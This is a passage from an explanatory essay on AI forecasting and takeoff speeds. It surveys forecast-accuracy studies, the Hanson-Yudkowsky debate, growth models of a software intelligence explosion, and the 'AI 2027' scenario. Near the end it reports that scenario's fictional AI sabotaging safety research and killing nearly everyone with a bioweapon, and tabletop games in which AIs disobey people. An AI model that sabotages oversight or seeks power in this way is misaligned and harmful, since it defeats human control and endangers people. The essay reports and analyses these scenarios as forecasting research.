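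The most useful comparison is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, which listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight experts rated each one on a five-point scale. They judged that about 45 percent had happened in time. The successes included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the worst failures included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

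About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with no more than about half in any other field. Albright attributed this to trends of rising capability and falling cost that people could already see in 1967. The result is the best independent support for Kurzweil's claim that information technology is unusually predictable. But all the forecasts covered the same thirty-three years, so they cannot show how accuracy declines as the forecast period lengthens.

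Kahn and Wiener were also too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, acknowledged that this could mean several things, and used their second list to interpret it. That list had 25 less likely innovations, which they gave odds of between one to five and five to one, or chances of 17 to 83 percent. They must therefore have given the first hundred chances above 83 percent, and only about half that many came true.

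*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) compared how often forecasts succeeded at different distances into the future. Mullins's team took 769 forecasts, each for at least ten years ahead, from sixteen reports on subjects such as technology, energy, population and the economy. They could establish the outcome of 435. Forecasts for ten years ahead succeeded 34 percent of the time, those for eleven to twenty years 33 percent, and those for more than twenty years 36 percent. On the face of it, there was no horizon beyond which forecasts became less reliable.

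The scoring rule probably explains much of this. Unless a forecast gave its own range of dates, it counted as a success if the event came within 30 percent of the time predicted. A ten-year forecast therefore had to be right to within three years, but a thirty-year forecast could be off by nine. The study shows that forecasters' errors grew no faster than roughly in proportion to how far ahead they were predicting, but not that they could date an event thirty years away as precisely as one ten years away.

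Forecasts that extrapolated a measured trend succeeded most often, at 48 percent, compared with 16 percent for forecasts from expert opinion. This also seems to favour Kurzweil's method. But nearly all of the 61 expert-opinion forecasts came from one 1964 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, so the difference may reflect the quality of that report.

Some collections of forecasts have a better record. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, checked forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons of 2020. An article in War on the Rocks cites quantitative research to argue that even thirty-year forecasts of military technology have been surprisingly good. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, considered Kott and Perconti's study, Albright's, and the one by Mullins, which he had commissioned.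 He concluded that it is difficult to learn much from any of them.

Most old forecasts, he explained, were too vague to score. A 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 could be true or false, depending on whether a chess program counts. By contrast, a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 is easy to check, and was about 4 percent too high. Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities, had little reason to care about accuracy and left no baseline for judging their results. He was not persuaded by Mullins's estimate of how well random guesses would have done. His review therefore does not support a conclusion either way about whether forecasting works beyond ten or twenty years.

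Muehlhauser thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these faults. Tetlock had asked experts for probabilities on questions with fixed answers. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead, the last of which came due in 2022. The forecasters had estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons or that their borders would change.

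Specialists forecast better than well-informed generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with distance into the future on subjects where expertise had given no short-run advantage. In a later reply, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, Tetlock and colleagues counted the rule that accuracy falls with distance among the generalisations their study undercuts. The results suggest that some subjects can be predicted further ahead than others, as Tyler argued against Vinge, and that knowledge of causes can extend the range of prediction.

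The researchers chose these subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Borders and nuclear status change slowly, with 5 to 25 percent of cases changing over 25 years. AI has changed faster, so the 25-year results are a poor guide to how well anyone can predict what it will be like in 2045. The samples were also small, and the experts had answered in a hurry.

Tetlock and colleagues also explain how some forecasts can become more confident over longer periods. If an event has a chance *f* of happening each year, independently of other years, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. An event with a 1 percent chance each year is very unlikely next year but has a 63 percent chance of happening within a century. A forecaster can thus have good reason to expect an event eventually but almost no idea when it will happen. In 1997 Tetlock and colleagues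 asked some of the experts about the risk of nuclear war over the next fifty and a hundred years, and the hundred-year forecasts run until 2097.

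## The takeoff debate: from an unpredictable break to a measurable jump

After Vinge gave up the literal meaning of "unknowable" in 1998, Hanson told him that their real disagreement was about timing. Much of the later work on the Singularity is about the timing of *takeoff*, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. People argue about how long takeoff will last and whether it will begin with a sudden jump.

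A takeoff is fast if it takes little time. It is discontinuous if some measure of progress jumps far above its earlier trend. A takeoff can be one without the other. A quantity that has doubled every month for years is growing very fast, but anyone who has followed it can extend the curve. A discontinuous jump can also matter very little. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*), but it ran at a loss for years and ended up laying telegraph cable.

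### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects a long series of blog posts from late 2008 in which the two argued about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly, or "foom". Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools all help to improve one another. The company plans to keep the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. By his count, no more than three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

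The nearest real case Hanson knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people should use computers to build tools that would help them build better tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding a few years later and broke up. Hanson concluded that a tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. A single team is therefore unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else.

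Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak, and that this was part of the reason Engelbart did not take over the world as human brains had. He stressed recursivity, his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. A better mouse helped Engelbart's programmers a little, but they still had the same brains. An AI that improved its own design would also become a better designer.

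Hanson also listed conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. The gap is large if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and small if information leaks between rivals or they buy parts from one another. He thought that the form of life now found on Earth had apparently wiped out any others, while farming and industry spread more evenly because by then information leaked much more easily. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added recursivity to it. This made part of the dispute measurable, since an observer can count how many months the second-best AI company is behind the best.

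So far, several rival companies have built AI systems of similar ability, which fits Hanson's view better than Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's claim was about machines that improve themselves largely without people. AI companies still rely on human researchers, so their record is weak evidence against his claim.

### Growth modes

Hanson doubted that one project would take over the world, but he did not expect slow change. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (2000) described two million years of estimated world output as three modes of exponential growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, and each grew about a hundred times faster than the one before. If the pattern continues, a new mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time "measured in days, not years".

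At one doubling every fifteen years, output would take 120 years to double eight times, a 256-fold increase, so on this forecast the industrial mode would not have long to run. Hanson estimated the next mode's doubling time by applying earlier speed-ups to the present doubling time. In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, he put the industrial economy's doubling time at fifteen years, a speed-up of about sixty times over farming. He thought it was still approaching its true value of six years, which would make the speed-up 150-fold. Another sixtyfold speed-up from fifteen years gives a doubling time of three months, while another 150-fold speed-up from six years gives about fifteen days. The earlier *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) allowed anything from one month to four years.

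Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode. The qualification is necessary because the pattern includes only two changes of mode, and the figures for most of those two million years are guesses. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had modelled the same history wrote that the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might give no more insight than informal debate.

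The data also fit other curves. Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long the world economy took to double each time since the year 0: roughly 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15, after which doublings took longer again. Alexander's hyperbola describes this list about as well as Hanson's steps do, but the two suggest different kinds of warning. If growth comes in steps, the next mode could arrive while the growth rate still looks ordinary, whereas if the old hyperbola resumes, growth should speed up gradually.

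### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Bostrom's 2014 book called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. But as AI Impacts points out, writers seldom say what would count as a takeoff. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a test that economists could apply. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with about 3 percent now. Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in the history of the world economy, and Bostrom would probably have called it moderate.

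Christiano expected takeoff to be slow in this sense because a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, and a slightly worse version of an extremely powerful AI would have almost as large an effect. So before any AI could double the economy in a year, a weaker one should raise growth to perhaps 50 percent. He thought the history of technology mostly supported this argument, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

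Christiano considered the comparison with chimpanzees the best argument for a fast takeoff. Human brains are not very different from chimpanzee brains, yet groups of humans can radically outcompete groups of chimpanzees. If early AI is like a chimpanzee, it will be of little use until the last improvement suddenly makes it powerful. Christiano replied that evolution was never selecting chimpanzees for the ability to do science, whereas engineers will make each early AI as useful as they can. This is a good reply as long as engineers know which abilities to aim for. Christiano did not think his reply was conclusive, and Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

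The test can classify takeoffs differently even when they would feel much the same. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a forum post, supposes that AI can replace people completely and that its output triples every year. The world economy first doubles within a year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Four years before that year began, AI produced only about 1 percent as much as people did. The growth in AI output roughly doubled total output over those four years, and ordinary growth in human output pushed it past double, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is about half of human output. The economy grows by less than 70 percent over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

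When Yudkowsky debated Christiano in 2021, he rejected the premise of the test and expected growth to stay at something like 5 percent a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Other critics thought that people might lose control well before growth sped up, because an AI does not need to double the economy to gain military or political power. If these critics are right, output is the wrong quantity to watch. The test also has no deadline. A four-year doubling would settle the matter in Christiano's favour, but as long as no doubling of either kind has happened, nobody can tell whether takeoff will be fast, or slow but late, or will never come.

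### A model of the feedback

Good's argument about machines that design better machines did not include any quantities. Economists who study research have a simple model that supplies them. Let *S* be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking it gets out of a given set of chips, and let *R* be the research effort spent on improving it. The growth rate of *S* is then

(1/*S*)·d*S*/d*t* = *c*·*R*^*λ*·*S*^(−*β*),

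where *c* sets the time scale. The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how much extra research speeds up progress. The exponent *β* (beta) measures how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better and researchers use up the easy ideas.

While people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed set of chips, making the software twice as good doubles the research effort, so *R* is proportional to *S* and the growth rate is proportional to *S*^(*λ* − *β*). If *λ* is larger than *β*, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If *λ* is smaller, the rate falls, and if the two are equal, the rate stays constant and growth remains exponential.

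Each doubling takes 2^(*β* − *λ*) times as long as the one before. Suppose *λ* − *β* is 0.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next ones take 8.5, 6, 4.2 months and so on. As with von Foerster's population, these shrinking intervals add up to a finite time, here about 41 months. If *λ* − *β* is −0.5 instead, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, and the first four take 12, 17, 24 and 34 months.

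*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, illustrates the same threshold with an example about research papers. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the example, one AI writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling needs three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, and if the requirement keeps growing by half each time, the formula gives an infinite number of AIs after eight months. If the next doubling needs six papers instead, the two AIs take three months, and progress slows.

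Software can improve greatly even as progress slows. Davidson and Eth work through a case in which the first doubling takes one month and each later one takes 35 percent longer than the one before. The software becomes about thirty times better in a little under a year. None of these cases requires a discontinuity, since every step is an ordinary improvement that follows from the last.

### Estimating the ratio

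Growth speeds up if the ratio *λ*/*β* is above one. This ratio is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort, so researchers can estimate it now from human research, before AI does the research.

Epoch's researchers measured how much the computing power programs needed for the same performance fell over time, and compared this with the number of people working in the field. For computer vision, they got a ratio of about 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Their central estimates in four other areas were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of solving planning problems), 1.6 for learning by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Davidson and Eth thought these figures were too low for AI as a whole because they leave out entirely new abilities and improvements made after a system's main training. They guessed a ratio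 between 1 and 4, then reduced it to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed supply of chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) reports a later estimate by Davidson and Tom Houlden of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

These numbers lead to very different outcomes. The table shows what they imply if *λ* is one and the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Ratio *λ*/*β* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Formula becomes infinite after |
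|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.83 times | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | never |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 110 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 41 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | 30 months |

The estimate of 1.2 is close to the threshold, and its range includes both a rapid slowdown and an explosion. The length of the first doubling matters as much as the ratio. If it takes one month instead of twelve, every time in the last column is divided by twelve, so 110 months becomes about nine.

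Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses the estimates to make a forecast. Davidson and Houlden give a software explosion about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and only about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten years into that time. Their forecast is much less extreme than Good's picture of human intelligence left far behind, and its probabilities let readers compare it with other forecasts.

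*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a later forum post, calls the evidence for a ratio above one suggestive but highly uncertain. It argues that the usual models omit important factors and recommends targeted experiments. One reader would rather study the obstacles, such as AI's need for large amounts of data, that prevent it from doing particular research tasks.

### Chips, experiments and training time

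Researchers have always improved AI software while their supply of chips was growing. They may owe much of their success to the chips, since they test most new ideas by experiment. Suppose that chips and researchers grew at the same rate and each contributed half of the progress. Then an estimate that credits researchers with all the progress and gives a ratio of 2 should be corrected to 1. If chips grew faster than researchers, the correction is larger. Past trends can't easily separate the effects of chips and researchers because both grew at the same time, and this is the main reason the estimates range so widely.

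Davidson and Eth think that AI researchers could partly get around the shortage. More efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. Small experiments can also stand in for large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Very good researchers would also waste fewer experiments on errors and poor ideas. But people have often found improvements that work only at a new, larger scale, which a fixed supply of chips would not allow.

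Training the largest systems also takes months, and a loop cannot run faster than its slowest necessary step. Companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes thirty times more efficient, for example, they could train a system ten times larger in a third of the time. Davidson and Eth therefore expect training time to delay an explosion more than prevent it. But under their argument, progress may still depend on long training runs, and the doubling times in the table would then stop shrinking at a few months.

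If AI can't sustain accelerating progress by improving software alone, it might do so by improving hardware too. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops, in which AI writes better software, AI designs better chips, and AI and robots build more chip factories. They think there is about a 50 percent chance that software alone could sustain accelerating progress, rising to about 75 percent if AI also designs the chips and about 90 percent if robots build the factories as well. These estimates leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles.

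The later loops are stronger but slower. A new AI system takes about three months to train, new chip designs take many months to reach data centres in quantity, and a factory takes years to build. An explosion that needed factories would give people much more time to notice it. The reasoning about factories is also the simplest, because twice as many robots can build new robots twice as fast, unless raw materials run short.

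All of these loops would eventually reach physical limits, so the formula's infinity is irrelevant. Davidson and colleagues guess that software could improve by a factor of about ten trillion on the same chips, or some 43 doublings. They compare this with about four steps as large as the one from GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose output was mostly rambling, to GPT-3, which could write working code. Their estimate of the limit is one of the least certain numbers in the subject.

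### How often has technology jumped?

Christiano argued that a slightly worse machine usually comes first, and Yudkowsky expected a sharp break. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group extended until April 2020, looked at how often technologies have jumped. Its researchers searched for developments that looked abrupt and gathered data on 38 related trends in 21 areas, such as bridge length and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. They chose trends likely to contain jumps.

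They measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stands at 600 and has been growing by 2 a year. If it reaches 800 five years later, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. The researchers called a jump substantial if it amounted to at least ten years and large if it amounted to at least a hundred. They called a jump robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough for the new point to stand well outside it.

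Twenty of the 38 trends contained a substantial discontinuity. The researchers counted 88 of these, 39 of them large, and traced them to 63 events. Most came from trends too irregular to give a firm expectation. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
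- the George Washington Bridge in New York
- the Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile
- a ceramic superconductor found in 1987

The size of a technological jump depends on how it is measured. Nuclear weapons were worth about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy released per weight of explosive. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful, and in 1945 they became about 4,500 times as powerful. But AI Impacts found no clear improvement in how much explosive power a government could buy for the same money. The first telegraph cable was a jump of about 2,000 years for a short message, but it was so slow that a text of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

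The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the largest British warships had grown along a curve closer to a hyperbola, which would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Grace, who led the work, noted that nobody seems to have built a larger ship for forty years after this "ship size singularity".

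Someone who followed the progress of rockets could have foreseen at least one of the jumps. Rockets had been improving gradually, but they did not count towards the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to reach the other side. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so to cross the Atlantic it must first reach about 7,000 knots, far faster than any aeroplane of the time. The first missile with enough range would therefore raise the record sharply. Aeroplanes had caused a smaller jump in the same way in 1919. AI might cause a similar jump in research if it improves gradually but cannot replace a human researcher until it can do every part of the job.

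Grace calculated that large, robust jumps happened about once per thousand years in each trend. At that rate, any one measure of AI has about a 3 percent chance of such a jump over thirty years. Since the researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, the rate is more likely too high than too low for technology in general. But large, robust jumps accounted for about 14 percent of all the progress in the trends, so the yearly rate may be too low for a field that makes a lot of progress in a few years. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 and image recognition around 2012, contained a jump of even ten years' progress.

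Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in AI than in shipbuilding. Davidson and Eth estimate that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. At that rate, a ten-year discontinuity would be a sudden millionfold improvement. An overnight hundredfold improvement would astonish researchers but count as only about three years of progress. The study is therefore good evidence that enormous jumps are uncommon, but much weaker evidence about smaller jumps that would still surprise a government.

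Grace also found that the rate of progress had changed sharply at some point in fifteen of the trends, and that in fourteen of these a change coincided with a discontinuity. She thought the link needed checking. If it holds, the jump may matter less than the faster growth that follows it.

### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus looked in ordinary American statistics for signs of an approaching break. He argued that the key question is how easily computers and software can replace labour and other conventional inputs. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and a value above one means that replacement is easy. Suppose output depends equally on computers and labour, and computing grows a thousandfold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 1.25, which Nordhaus used in one simulation,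 the economists' standard formula gives about 96 times as much output. With an elasticity of 0.5, output does not quite double, and no further amount of computing can take it past double, because the fixed amount of labour limits it.

Nordhaus derived six signs that should appear if computers were taking over production in this way. Gulf News' *Robot-driven super productivity still a fantasy* describes several of them. Productivity was not accelerating. The prices of machines and other investment goods were not falling faster and faster relative to wages, and the capital stock was not rising quickly relative to output. Capital owners' share of national income was rising, as the theory requires, but only modestly. Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that four of the six measures had moved in the wrong direction. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. *Are we approaching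 the singularity?* summarizes his conclusion as no Singularity before 2100.

Critics replied that the feedback in Good's argument starts only when machines can do the research, so earlier statistics could not show it. They are right that the tests cannot rule out a later explosion. But the reply suits Yudkowsky's view better than Christiano's. Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until the explosion, so he can ignore the tests. Christiano expected weaker AI to change the economy first, so on his view Nordhaus's measures should move years before the most powerful machines arrive. For him, the tests are a useful way to detect that change early, though they had not yet shown it.

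A report from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk, gives the economic record less weight as a guide. It acknowledges that growth of 30 percent a year would far exceed anything observed, and that limits to automation might prevent it. But growth has sped up greatly over history, and the report argues that 120 years of steady growth is too little evidence to rule out another increase.

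### Thorstad's objections

In "Against the singularity hypothesis" (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad places the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving machines will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, which its leading philosophical defenders, David Chalmers and Bostrom, have not supplied. Chalmers, for example, assumed that a more intelligent designer is proportionately better at designing intelligent machines, but Thorstad sees little reason to expect this to hold for long.

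Thorstad gives several reasons to expect growth to slow instead. Good ideas become harder to find, some step in the process usually holds up the rest, and physical limits eventually apply. The first reason corresponds to the exponent *β* in the feedback model. He cites the finding that the semiconductor industry now needs more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip at the same rate. But an eighteenfold increase is only a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about twenty times over the same period. The ratio of transistor doublings to researcher doublings is therefore close to five, well above the threshold of one. Ideas can become much harder to find without stopping an explosion, as long as each success adds enough researchers.

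His most interesting objection is that intelligence may grow much more slowly than what people measure. In chess and Go, engineers have needed exponential growth in computing power to get linear gains in playing strength. Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint" had the same form. If this is true in general, 43 doublings of *S* would bring only 43 equal steps in ability, which sounds much less like an explosion.

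Whether 43 steps add up to a large gain depends on the size of each one. If each added 50 points to a chess rating, together they would add 2,150, and the better player's odds under Elo's formula would be more than 200,000 to one. Linear gains can make one side almost certain to win, at least in chess. Nobody has a rating scale for science or politics, so we can't calculate the machines' advantage there in the same way. Thorstad is justified in saying that the measured curves don't establish a vast increase in intelligence, but his objection doesn't make one unlikely.

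### What a measured takeoff leaves unknown

In the example with *λ* − *β* equal to 0.5, the fourteenth doubling takes about 97 hours, close to the transition of less than a hundred hours that Vinge feared most. Training times and other delays would probably prevent doublings this short. Even if they did not, the earlier doublings would together have taken more than three years, and someone who measured the first few could have seen the intervals shrinking. In the model, a change this fast can follow a long warning, provided that the companies measure their progress and let other people see the results, whereas Vinge imagined that it would come without any obvious warning.

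The models also allow some forecasts about who would gain power. Davidson and colleagues expect an explosion in software alone to happen first in the United States and to favour the owners of chips and algorithms. If the explosion also needed new chip designs, power would probably spread more widely, to countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If it needed robots and factories, China and the Gulf states might play a larger part because of their strong industrial base and looser regulation. These forecasts rely on facts about ownership and industry that people can check today, and they are most useful for the beginning of a takeoff, when people still control the machines.

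Beyond that point the models are of little use. *S* measures how much thinking a set of chips can do, but it doesn't determine what the machines will think about or want. Two takeoffs could follow the same curve even if the machines cared about people in only one of them.

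## AI 2027: a forecast carried into the period of fast change

A takeoff model projects how AI abilities will grow, but leaves out the companies and governments around the machines. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) adds them in a story that runs month by month through 2027 and then continues to 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the story on 3 April 2025. Readers can now compare most of its first two years with actual events.

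### A story with numbers in it

The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They relied on trends in computing power and test scores, comments from hundreds of readers, and more than a dozen tabletop exercises in which players acted out the development of advanced AI. Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

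The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. A "progress multiplier" measures how much the AI speeds up that research. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it.

| Date in the story | State of OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Useful coding assistant that needs careful management | 1.5 |
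| January 2027 | Almost as good as the best human research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Better than any human at coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Most human researchers can no longer contribute | 10 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into ability. In the scenario, about half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal speed. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times faster. In March 2027, OpenBrain's AI workforce equals 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each sped up thirty times, but bottlenecks limit algorithmic progress to four times the speed it would have without AI.

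In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. Later that year, after signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the machines kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, a delay of a few months is enough to make the American AI safe. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that they had tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on such luck, but could not make the politics realistic.

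Any story this detailed is very unlikely to come true as written. Lifland gave the particular goals that the AI acquires perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance, although they were the team's best guess. He also noted that a story made only of likely events is too calm, and thought theirs probably was. If something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest event will never include it, even though it has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years.

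The forecast date for the superhuman coder was based partly on work by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures AI's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The best systems' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and every four months since 2024. The forecasters started from a horizon of 30 minutes and assumed that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a little over a year. Going from half an hour to a working year of 2,000 hours takes about twelve doublings. At four months each, doublings that began in April 2025 would continue until spring 2029.

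But the forecasters also assumed that each doubling would be 15 percent easier than the last. If each one takes 15 percent less time, twelve doublings need only 23 months, which brings the date forward by two years, to early 2027. Any number of doublings would then take less than 27 months in total, so the time horizon becomes infinite in mid-2027. The curve is hyperbolic, like von Foerster's. The forecasters had reasons for the assumption, including the help AI would give to AI research, but seven years of data were not enough to establish it.

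The title also misled many readers. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year for the superhuman coder to arrive, but each member thought it would probably come later. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it an even chance of arriving, ranged from 2028 to 2030. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining the difference between the most likely year and the median.

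### Where the confidence drops

"AI 2027" states, just before its story reaches January 2027, that its forecast is much less certain from there on. Through the end of 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. After that, AI begins to speed up its own development, with effects the paper describes as "inherently much less predictable". In the story, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming all humans at everything within a year. The paper describes a pace up to five times faster or slower as plausible, so this could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

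The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page puts the limit slightly later. The team's tabletop exercise starts in April 2027, which the page describes as the last period that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction", because governments will consider extreme moves after that. The team has run the exercise more than thirty times. Every game has included cyberattacks and most have ended with superintelligence, but the AIs obey people in only some of the games. In some games China invades Taiwan, and a few have ended in a world war. The games help identify possible outcomes but are a poor way to estimate their probability, since every game starts from the same position and assumes the superhuman coder already exists.

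Unlike Vinge's limit, this one comes from a feedback loop of unknown strength and from decisions that people will make, and it would exist even if the new machines thought exactly as humans do. The team still made forecasts beyond it, but with much wider ranges.

### Grading the first predictions

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) compared the story with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the forecast, and found that overall progress was about 65 percent as fast as predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. For example, companies had marketed AI agents as personal assistants, which few people used, while programmers quickly adopted coding agents.

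The worst numerical miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In the story, rivals trail OpenBrain by three to nine months, but Lifland and Kokotajlo put the real gap between the leading American companies at two months at most.

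The team got 65 percent by averaging the scores within categories first. A plain average of the 15 predictions gives 75 percent, because seven of them concerned computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. The score for time horizons is even less certain. The team originally published a graph with an error, and progress was 66 percent as fast as the curve in that graph but 104 percent as fast as a corrected one.

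If progress continues at a fraction *p* of the forecast speed, an event that AI 2027 places *m* months after April 2025 will happen *m*/*p* months after that date. At 65 percent, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. This assumes that the same correction applies to every kind of progress, which was doubtful for Kurzweil's predictions and is doubtful here because revenue and test scores moved at very different speeds.

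In July Lifland and Kokotajlo added a note that the pace was "more like 75%", and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent. Progress had picked up, but the AI Futures Project had also dropped its oldest predictions from the calculation, including the test scores for mid-2025, which removed the worst miss. The team also reported two new failed predictions. In the story, China's leader commits the country fully to AI in mid-2026 and starts to merge its AI companies, but the team had seen no sign of this. The story also gave OpenBrain, its fictional AI company, better security than the real companies had.

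Kurzweil gave himself marks twice as high as outside volunteers gave him. The AI Futures team graded themselves more harshly, published their data and said that some of their successes had been easy. But so far they have only been able to grade the part of the forecast that they considered well grounded.

### The forecast of a normal technology

Twelve days after the scenario appeared, two Princeton computer scientists published the best-known opposing forecast, *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025). They expected AI's effects to arrive slowly, and they rejected the picture of AI as a separate, highly autonomous species. They did not use "normal" to mean unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

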